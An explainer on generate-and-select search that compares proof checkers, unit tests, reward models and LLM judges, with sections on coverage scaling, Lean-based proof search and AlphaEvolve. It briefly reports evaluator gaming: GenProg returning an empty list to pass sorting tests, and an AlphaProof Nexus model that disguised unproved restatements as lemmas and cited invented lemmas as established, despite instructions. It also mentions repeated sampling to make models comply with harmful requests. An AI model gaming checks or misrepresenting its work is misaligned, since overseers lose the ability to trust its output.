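# Generate-and-select search: automatic checkers compared with noisy and learned evaluators

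## What is generate-and-select search, and what does its evaluator do?

Generate-and-select search solves a problem by producing many candidate solutions, scoring them and keeping the best. A *generator* proposes the candidates. It may be random mutation, a language model or an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools). An *evaluator* scores each candidate, or accepts or rejects it. Engineers began evolving designs on computers this way in the 1960s, and the method is now a standard way to get better answers from large language models (LLMs). How well it works depends heavily on the evaluator. A program can check the answer for some tasks, but for others the search has to rely on a person's judgment or a trained model's estimate.

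### One task, three searches

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. A language model writes the candidate functions, and the evaluator is a set of twenty test lists with their correct outputs.

*Resampling* draws one candidate and runs the tests. If the candidate passes, the search submits it and stops; otherwise, the search discards it and draws another. The evaluator only has to return yes or no, and nobody needs to set the number of draws in advance.

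*Best-of-N* draws a fixed number of candidates, say 100, scores each one and submits the one with the highest score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for mathematics problems, with a trained model supplying the scores. For the sorting function, the score could be the number of tests passed. Best-of-N always submits something, even when all 100 candidates are bad, because it compares candidates with each other. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) likewise distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of a group, from verification, which checks each candidate separately against a criterion of correctness.

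*Evolutionary search* scores a population of candidates, keeps mostly the better ones, makes new candidates by changing these slightly or combining two of them, and repeats for many rounds. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) describes an experiment that evolved sorting programs. Each run began with a random collection of programs and continued until one evolved that worked. The evaluator measured how far the number at each position in the output list was from the number that belonged there. It made the same comparison with a list in reverse order, and the final scale ran from −1 for a perfectly reversed list to 1 for a perfectly sorted one. A program that partly sorted the list therefore earned partial credit. This matters a great deal at the start, when every program is wrong and a pass-or-fail test would give them all the same score, leaving no basis for selection.

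In evolutionary computation, the evaluator is called the *fitness function*. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe it as an automated criterion that expresses the researcher's goal, for example by scoring a legged robot on how far it walks before it falls. Variation can be blind, or a language model can rewrite the selected programs, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

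Resampling and best-of-N draw each candidate independently, so the evaluator affects only which one is returned. In evolutionary search, the scores also determine which candidates the generator works from in the next round. This helps if near misses lead towards good solutions. If every candidate except the one good answer is equally bad, the scores can't guide the search, and random drawing does as well.

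### Generating a good candidate and picking it

A search can fail because no good candidate turned up, or because one turned up and the evaluator passed it over. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

The first factor is *coverage*, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, so it rises with every extra draw as long as p is above zero. The second factor does not necessarily rise with N. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows formally that if a selector has no information about quality beyond the candidates themselves, drawing any number of extra candidates does not reliably help it tell good ones from bad.

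Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, can be much higher than the share for which the selected answer is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt 128 competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the best accuracy from taking the most common answer or using a reward model (a model trained on preferences or labels to output a numerical score) rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, more than half of the problems therefore had a correct answer among the samples, but the selection method submitted a wrong one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) is named for this gap.

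Montgomery and colleagues note that even a perfect evaluator fails if no correct solution is among the samples. The product form best fits resampling and best-of-N. In evolutionary search the two factors are harder to separate, because a misleading score in an early round changes which candidates are generated later.

### How an evaluator goes wrong

A *false acceptance* occurs when the evaluator accepts a wrong candidate. For example, a sorting function that drops repeated numbers will pass all twenty tests if no test list contains a repeat. A *false rejection* occurs when the evaluator rejects a correct candidate, such as a function that sorts correctly but exceeds the time limit. Automatic checks are prone to both errors. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that unit tests can miss edge cases, while automatic checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise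 only some of the valid responses.

The *false acceptance rate* is the probability that the evaluator accepts a candidate, given that the candidate is wrong. An evaluator that accepts most correct candidates can still have a high false acceptance rate. Iyengar analysed data from a panel of eight LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score, accept or compare candidates. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a judge picked at random from the panel accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones.

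An evaluator's errors can also be divided into *noise*, which averages out when it scores the same candidate repeatedly, and *bias*, which recurs every time. Software tests show both. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real bug reports, have test suites that give inconsistent results on the same code. In some of these cases, the candidate doesn't fix the order of a set's items, so it passes on some runs and fails on others. Rerunning the tests would expose this. In CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, they found bias, which rerunning does not fix. Of the 122 test problems that came with Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, often because the problem allowed several right outputs but the tests accepted only one.

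LLM judges vary from call to call, but taking a majority vote over several calls helps only if most of the judges are right about the candidate being evaluated. Iyengar tested voting by sending each call to a random judge from a panel of eight. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a majority of nine calls accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call did. On MATH-500, the same vote raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, because the judges there make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

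Bias matters more in a search than in a single evaluation because a search tries many candidates and keeps those that score well, including those that score well for a bad reason. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution, received a faulty sorting program and tests that measured whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests scored as sorted because an empty list has nothing out of order. More test lists of the same kind would not have caught this, but a single check that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have.

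### The evaluators compared

The table lists the evaluators that matter most for this kind of search. "Exploit" means that selection can raise the score without a matching increase in what people wanted. The term doesn't imply that the generator intends this.

| Evaluator | What a pass or high score certifies | What a call costs | Do its errors repeat? | Can a search exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
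| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement as written | Computer time, usually little | It makes no false acceptances if its own code is correct; a proof that exceeds the time limit tends to fail again | Only where the formal statement differs from what people meant |
| Compiler | The code is well formed | Computer time, usually very little | Yes | Yes, trivially: wrong code can compile |
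| Unit tests | The program behaves as expected on the tested inputs | The time to run the program | Mostly: a missing case stays missing, though flaky tests vary | Yes, through anything the tests leave out |
| Measured score (speed, error, distance) | The candidate reached that value under the conditions of measurement | From milliseconds to hours of simulation | Measurement jitter averages out; a badly chosen measure repeats its error | Yes, where the measure and the goal part ways |
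| Human rater | A person approved of the candidate or preferred it | Paid time, often minutes or more | Lapses average out across raters; shared blind spots do not | Yes, though the cost of each call slows the search |
| Reward model | The candidate resembles work that its training labels marked as good | One pass through a model | Yes: the same input normally gets the same score | Yes |
| LLM judge | A language model approved of the candidate under a given prompt | From a short reply to more than the candidate itself cost | Partly: verdicts vary, but some wrong answers win approval repeatedly | Yes |

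The proof checker is the standard example of a *sound checker*, an automatic evaluator that never accepts a candidate violating the stated specification. Unit tests are an *incomplete check* because they test only part of what people want. The table includes the compiler because it is easy to overrate. It checks only that code is well formed, so a "sorting" function that returns its input unchanged compiles as readily as a correct one. A search that relied on the compiler alone would not favor a function that sorts over any other that compiles, but a compiler is useful for quickly discarding broken candidates before a slower evaluator runs.

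When the computation for a search is fixed, using more of it on evaluation leaves less for generating candidates. Montgomery and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed to generate and evaluate 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Scoring all 32 with a small reward model added 2% to the operations used to generate them. Judging each solution once with a much larger model that wrote out its reasoning took over 50% more operations than generating the solutions.

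Evaluators also differ in the form of their output. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, reward models give continuous scores and LLM judges usually give discrete ones. A yes-or-no verdict suits resampling and a continuous score suits best-of-N, though a threshold turns any score into a verdict. Neither form is better in general. Iyengar compared accepting answers that judges approved with choosing the answer that had the highest combined score from several weak evaluators. On MATH-500, 86–93% of the answers submitted by highest score were correct, against about 81% of those accepted by judges. On GPQA, choosing by highest score got about 43% correct, below the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

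### Why a false acceptance usually costs more than a false rejection

Suppose one candidate sorting function in ten is correct, and the search resamples until the evaluator accepts one. With a perfect evaluator, this takes ten draws on average. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 20% of the correct functions, the average rises to 12.5 draws, but the accepted function is still always correct.

If the evaluator instead accepts 5% of wrong functions and never rejects a correct one, each draw has a 10% chance of yielding a correct acceptance and a 4.5% chance of yielding a wrong one, so about 31% of searches end on a wrong function. The search also stops sooner, after about seven draws, and so looks more efficient. On a harder task, where only one candidate in a hundred is correct, the same 5% rate means that about five searches in six end on a wrong answer. More computing does not help, because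 the search ends at the first acceptance and the accepted candidate is never rechecked.

Stroebl and colleagues make the same argument: after a false rejection, one can keep generating samples until a correct one is accepted, but a larger budget does not help distinguish false acceptances from true ones. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, measured this asymmetry when many mathematics, programming and formal-proof problems share one budget. A policy that chose the next problem based on a related model's past success beat taking the unsolved problems in turn by up to 14 percentage points. Bae then added simulated evaluator errors on four hard sets of problems. A false rejection rate of 20% barely changed the policy's advantage, while a false acceptance rate of 2% removed about 40% of it and a rate of 5% left at most 0.6 points. A problem leaves the pool once the evaluator accepts an answer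 to it, right or wrong. The generator solved only 1–9% of its attempts on these sets, so a 5% false acceptance rate was large by comparison. These figures measure the gain from one way of dividing a budget, and plain accuracy may not fall at the same rate.

False rejections do become harmful when there is no second attempt. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue and no evaluator, an agent resolved 32.5% of them. When an LLM judge had to approve the attempt first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them. Repeated rejections can also be harmful, because if an evaluator rejects every correct solution to a problem, more samples will never get one through. Stroebl and colleagues consider that possibility and doubt that it arises in practice.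 The CodeContests tests are a partial example, since on the faulty problems they reject any correct program that doesn't happen to print the particular output they check for.

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate rather than accepting one that passes a check, so a wrong candidate that outscores every correct one does the same damage as a wrongly accepted one. Drawing more candidates gives such a candidate more chances to appear. In evolutionary search, the run can continue after the mistake. A wrongly favoured program becomes a parent, and later rounds build on whatever earned it the score. Wrongly discarding a program can do more harm in evolutionary search than in resampling, because the search also loses the programs that might have descended from it.

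## How does repeated sampling scale when a sound checker picks the answer?

A search that uses a sound checker succeeds whenever the generator produces a correct candidate and the checker finishes checking it in the time allowed. Its success rate therefore equals its coverage, so the benefit of repeated sampling depends on how quickly coverage grows with the number of attempts. Coverage grows fast on a single problem but much more slowly across problems of mixed difficulty, some of which stay unsolved at any realistic budget.

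### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written as code. The formal-proof systems in this section all use one called Lean. The user states a theorem and writes its proof as a series of *tactics*, which are commands for elementary proof steps. Lean executes the tactics one at a time and tracks the goals that remain (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). The proof is complete when no goals are left. A tactic called "sorry" closes any goal without proving it. People can use it to leave gaps while they work, but a finished proof must not contain it.

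Some tactics are elaborate programs and may have bugs, but Lean does not rely on them being correct. The tactics build a fully detailed proof, and a small component called the *kernel* checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If a faulty tactic or a language model produces a step that the rules do not allow, the kernel rejects the proof. The guarantee depends on the kernel and the axioms that the proof assumes, not on who or what wrote the proof.

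A generator can therefore be wrong 999 times in 1,000 without making the final answer less reliable. The failures only add the computing time needed to write and check them. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches what they meant, because the kernel checks only the statement it receives.

### Why coverage rises quickly on one problem and slowly on many

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

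With p = 0.01, coverage is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that every attempt has failed is about 1 in 23,000. When p is small, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p attempts.

A benchmark contains problems with many values of p. The table shows an invented benchmark with equal numbers of problems at four difficulty levels.

| Chance of success per attempt | Coverage at N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
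|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average over all problems | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Each group of problems goes from rarely solved to almost always solved within a few tenfold increases in the number of samples, N. Average coverage rises only 23 to 25 percentage points per tenfold increase, because each increase mostly helps the next-hardest group. If every problem had the average chance of success, about 2.8% per sample, coverage would be 94% at N = 100.

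Real data show the same effect. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark on an average of 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this spread produces a power law, in which the share of failures shrinks in proportion to N^(−b) for some constant b. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so after many attempts the remaining failures come almost entirely from problems where p is around 1/N or less. What matters, then, is how many very hard problems there are. Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 follows C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. Averaging the failure probability over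 the problems gives

share of failures ≈ ∫ e^(−Np) · C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. Halving the failures then takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts: twice as many if b = 1, but 16 times as many if b = 0.25. Schaeffer and colleagues state the result for the negative logarithm of coverage, which is almost the same as the failure share once coverage is high. They also prove the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this kind of pile-up of very hard problems.

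Tests of this explanation used mathematics problems and repeated attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. The failure rate on each individual problem or request fell exponentially, while the average usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the explanation. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard cases, and its average improved faster than a power law. The same analysis can forecast coverage from a smaller sample. In tests on synthetic data, fitting the distribution of single-attempt success rates gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a curve to the averages. But a few thousand attempts cannot measure a success rate of one in a million, so a long-range forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution where there are no data.

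### The 2024 experiments on repeated sampling

Much of this analysis uses samples that Brown and colleagues released in 2024. Their models are now old, but the design is still a clear test of coverage against selection. They used five tasks: two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and MATH), 130 competition problems stated in Lean, the programming problems of CodeContests, and the software issues of SWE-bench Lite. The models made up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange with software tools. Lean checked the formal proofs, and tests checked the code. For the word problems, the researchers compared final answers with the answer key, which someone with a new problem would not have.

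Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some of the largest relative gains came from very weak models. Over 10,000 attempts, Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of the Lean problems than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one, although its coverage curve there did not fit a power law well. The code results are less reliable than the Lean results because incorrect code can pass unit tests.

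Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. This comparison assumes that tests are available to pick out the successful attempt.

On the word problems, which had no automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried selecting the most common answer, the answer that a reward model scored highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. Iyengar, working from the released samples, puts the plain majority vote on MATH at about 43%, while coverage reaches 98%. The vote fails because a wrong answer can be more common than the right one. If a model gets a problem right on 1% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer on 30%, more samples only make the vote more certain to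 pick the wrong answer.

The reward model had more information because it could read the reasoning as well as the answer. Brown and colleagues hand-checked the reasoning in 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the answer in the key, and judged it sound in over 90% of them, including on problems the model rarely solved. A better evaluator could therefore use the reasoning to tell good solutions from lucky guesses. They also found an error in the key, on the only GSM8K problem for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts.

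### Formal proof search up to 2026

Early Lean provers built on language models worked on textbook exercises and problems from school competitions. One from OpenAI proved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind later trained AlphaProof to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

Its successor, AlphaProof Nexus, works on open research problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues built a basic version in which several copies of an agent based on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro search independently. The model edits an unfinished proof, Lean tries to compile it, and any error message guides the next edit. If a round ends with gaps in the proof, the agent adds a note on what it has learned, and the next round starts from there. The coverage formula applies only loosely to these rounds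 because they are not independent draws, and p can rise as the agent learns from its failures. The full version adds a shared population of unfinished proofs that the agents can build on, and AlphaProof as a tool for filling gaps.

The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems (2.5%) posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the solved problems had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A search on an Erdős problem could run to 3,000 rounds before the team gave up. If a failed search cost as much as a successful one, each Erdős solution cost as much as about 39 searches.

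The basic version later solved the same nine Erdős problems, at a higher cost on the hardest. This suggests that a capable model in a loop with Lean can do much of what the more elaborate system does. But the comparison covers only problems the full version had already solved, so it does not show how many of the 353 the basic version would have solved by itself.

Other recent systems use Lean after the search is over. In August 2026, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which an internal version of its model Astra produced. According to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found the arguments, people then used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean proofs last. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten Lean proofs contain no "sorry". OpenAI put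 the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) takes this as the cost per problem, but the quoted statement gives it as the total, as does noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Willison also points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had tried without success. Without that number, we can't estimate coverage from the ten results.

Running Lean on a finished proof takes little work, but translating an argument into Lean can take a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* (2026) reports that finding the solution took 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took another 17. The translation can also differ from the original argument. According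 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the theorem may well hold, but readers cannot treat the Lean check as a check of the paper's argument.

### The 722 manuscripts

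On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a claimed result on about 9% of the problems. The rate of correct solutions could be lower, since some claims are partial and others may be wrong.

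About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs that Lean has not checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

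The release therefore mixes results from two kinds of selection. Readers need to examine the statement, novelty and importance of every result, but they also have to check the proof line by line if Lean hasn't checked it. A generator that writes hundreds of papers at once can easily produce proofs faster than qualified people can check them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

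### What a sound checker cannot supply

Lean rejects both a proof with one missing step and a hopeless one, so evolutionary search cannot use its verdict alone to tell which failed proofs are closer to correct.

One remedy is to break the theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and check each separately. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and the generator proves each with probability 0.2. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.2^5, or once in 3,125 attempts on average. If Lean checks the lemmas one by one and the search keeps those already proved, it needs an average of 25 attempts at single lemmas. This reduction depends on finding lemmas that are true and easier to prove than the theorem. AlphaProof can sometimes prove that a proposed lemma is false, which helps rule out false lemmas.

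AlphaProof Nexus also uses a learned evaluator to compare unfinished proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper language model rank them by plausibility, clarity and novelty, then converted the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The ratings influence which proofs the agents work on next. Lean still checks whether a proof is finished, so a bad rating can waste computing time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

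On problems the system had failed to solve, the team found that many of the top-rated unfinished proofs moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The model kept doing this even when told not to. Other proofs relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as established results. A search that used the ratings to choose its answer would have risked submitting such proofs.

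A checker also can't select a correct answer that the generator never produces. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts each. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check quickly, by testing a construction or comparing a formula with a known numerical value. Most of the leading models tested scored below 10%, though GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new solutions.

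A failed search also leaves it unclear whether more attempts would help. Even 10,000 failures show only that p is probably below about 0.03%, and a problem just under that level might be solved with a few times as many attempts. Switching to another generator may help more, but only if it is better on the problems where the first one fails. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across the MATH problems, so the two models tended to fail on the same problems.

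## What does evolution add when programs are scored automatically?

Many tasks have a score that a program can measure, such as the running time of code or the size of a mathematical object. Such a score can guide an evolutionary search, unlike a proof checker's verdict alone. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve, use a language model to change programs and evolve them towards better scores. AlphaEvolve has set records in mathematics and sped up Google's software, but experiments from 2026 suggest that on many tasks independent sampling does almost as well with the same amount of computing.

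### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies two pieces of code. One is a starting program, with markers around the parts that the system may change. It has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The other is the evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

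1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions on how to propose changes. The user can add equations, papers or advice.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a block of existing code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent to make a child program.
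5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The system stores the child in the database with its scores, so later rounds can build on it.

Scoring one program can take as much as 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can evaluate in stages. A new program runs on small or easy cases first and goes on to harder ones only if it does well enough. This saves a lot of time, but it discards any program that would have done well only on the hard cases. If the user wants a quality that is hard to measure in code, such as simplicity, AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade it in a separate call and add the grade to the other scores.

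If the system always picked the highest-scoring program as the parent, it could spend the whole search refining one idea. The database therefore borrows from two older methods. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. MAP-Elites groups programs by chosen features, such as length, and keeps the best in each group, so an unusual program can survive even when others score higher.

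FunSearch ran a simpler version of this loop. It evolved a single Python function of up to 10–20 lines to improve one score, and its prompts contained little besides earlier solutions. It used millions of samples from small models, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines in any programming language, usually needs only thousands of samples, and works better with stronger models. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) credit FunSearch with better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem. The cap set problem asks for the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three values per coordinate without any three lying on a line.

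### A worked evaluator: packing circles in a square

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives a small example of an evaluator. The task is to place N circles of equal size in a square with sides of length 1, making their radius as large as possible. A candidate program outputs only the centres of the circles, and the evaluator computes the largest radius at which they fit:

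r = the smaller of (a) the shortest distance from any centre to a side and (b) half the shortest distance between two centres

If the starting program puts the centres of two circles at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), each centre is 0.25 from the nearest side and half the distance between them is about 0.354. The score is the smaller of these, 0.25. An edit that moves the centres to (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) raises the distance to the sides to 0.3 and lowers half the distance between the centres to about 0.283, so the score rises to 0.283. The search can continue from there towards the best possible arrangement, which scores about 0.293.

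If the evaluator had reported only whether the radius reached 0.29, both programs would have failed, and the search would have had no basis for selecting the second over the first. The graded score is as hard to cheat as the pass-or-fail version because the evaluator itself calculates the radius from the centres. Apart from rounding errors, a program can raise its score only by finding a better packing.

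The program can produce the centres by any method, such as listing fixed coordinates or running its own optimisation. Georgiev and colleagues use this freedom in what they call search mode, where each candidate program is itself a search method. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and its score is the quality of the best construction it finds. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but the program it produces can test millions of constructions, each with little computation. The highest-scoring programs tend to make large improvements to poor constructions early in a run and fine adjustments later. Results obtained this way come partly from ordinary numerical optimisation and partly from the evolution of code.

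### AlphaEvolve's results and their baselines

The table gives some of the main results from Novikov and colleagues.

| Task | Baseline | AlphaEvolve's result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications |
| Arrange equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, all touching it | 592 spheres | 593 spheres |
| Lower the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |
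| Assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres | The rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Speed up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average |
| Speed up an attention routine used to run a language model | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |

The baseline of 49 multiplications comes from applying a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program and evolved it into a better tool for finding multiplication procedures. The evaluator recorded the fewest multiplications the tool reached and the share of random starts that reached that number. A tool could therefore score higher by becoming more reliable, even before it broke a record. The evaluator also rounded each procedure's entries to whole or half numbers, so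 that a successful procedure was exact. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known count for 14 combinations of matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems that ask for a mathematical object with some property as large or as small as possible. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The researchers think many of the matched constructions are already optimal.

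The engineering results needed further checks, because a program can become tuned to the cases used to score it. The data-centre search used a simulator built on past workloads. Google then tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured its effect again after deployment. For the Gemini routine, the team set aside half of the input sizes for testing. The attention routine had to match the original code on random inputs during the search, and human experts later confirmed that it was correct for all inputs.

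These tasks suit AlphaEvolve because code can score the candidates. Novikov and colleagues call the automated metric a key advantage but add that "it is also a limitation", since it rules out tasks that need experiments done by hand. They therefore focused on mathematics, computer science and the optimisation of computer systems.

### The 67 mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve more widely on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The team also reports cases where it fell short of published results. Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. The team thinks experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, so the clearest benefit may be working through many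 problems quickly.

Some of the most interesting results came from asking for a general rule instead of one good object. In this "generalizer mode", a program has to produce a construction for any size, and the evaluator averages its performance over many sizes. The team applied it to Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible. For a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

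p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. The best earlier bound had the same two leading terms but allowed a remainder that grew in proportion to p, so the improvement was slight.

The evaluator could test only finitely many primes, so a high score could not prove that the construction works for every prime. Google's reasoning system Deep Think therefore wrote a proof, which AlphaProof formalized in Lean. AlphaEvolve found another construction in four dimensions, but the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

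Human help made a large difference. One example is the related problem of Nikodym sets. In two dimensions, when the grid's side length q is the square of a prime, the known constructions leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve's constructions left out only about q log q points. When the team told it what size was possible, it quickly found much better constructions and eventually matched the known size. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's first attempt was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse well, but the mathematicians simplified it and improved on the best known bound. Experts in a problem always got better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts.

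The cost of a search varied with the difficulty of the problem. On a fairly simple inequality, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) cost 15 to 30 times less. Beating the published bound with it cost only a few dollars. The same cheap model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym constructions. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

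### How much of the gain comes from evolution?

AlphaEvolve combines an evolving population of programs with a language model, expert advice, a fast evaluator and a great deal of computing, so its successes alone do not show how much the population contributes. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing one component at a time on two tasks, the matrix multiplication search and the problem of touching spheres. Without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time and could not build on earlier improvements. This version did clearly worse for the same share of the computing budget. Removing background information from the prompt also worsened results on both tasks. Results on the matrix task also worsened when the system used only a small model, could edit only one part of the program, or could not improve its own prompts. The results, averaged over three runs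 per setting, support the value of evolution on these two tasks but provide little evidence about others.

Three runs may also be too few for a fair comparison. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 rounds for each method on each task. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last by the expected result of a single run but first by the best of 40 runs. Comparing one run per method would therefore have picked the wrong method for anyone able to do many runs.

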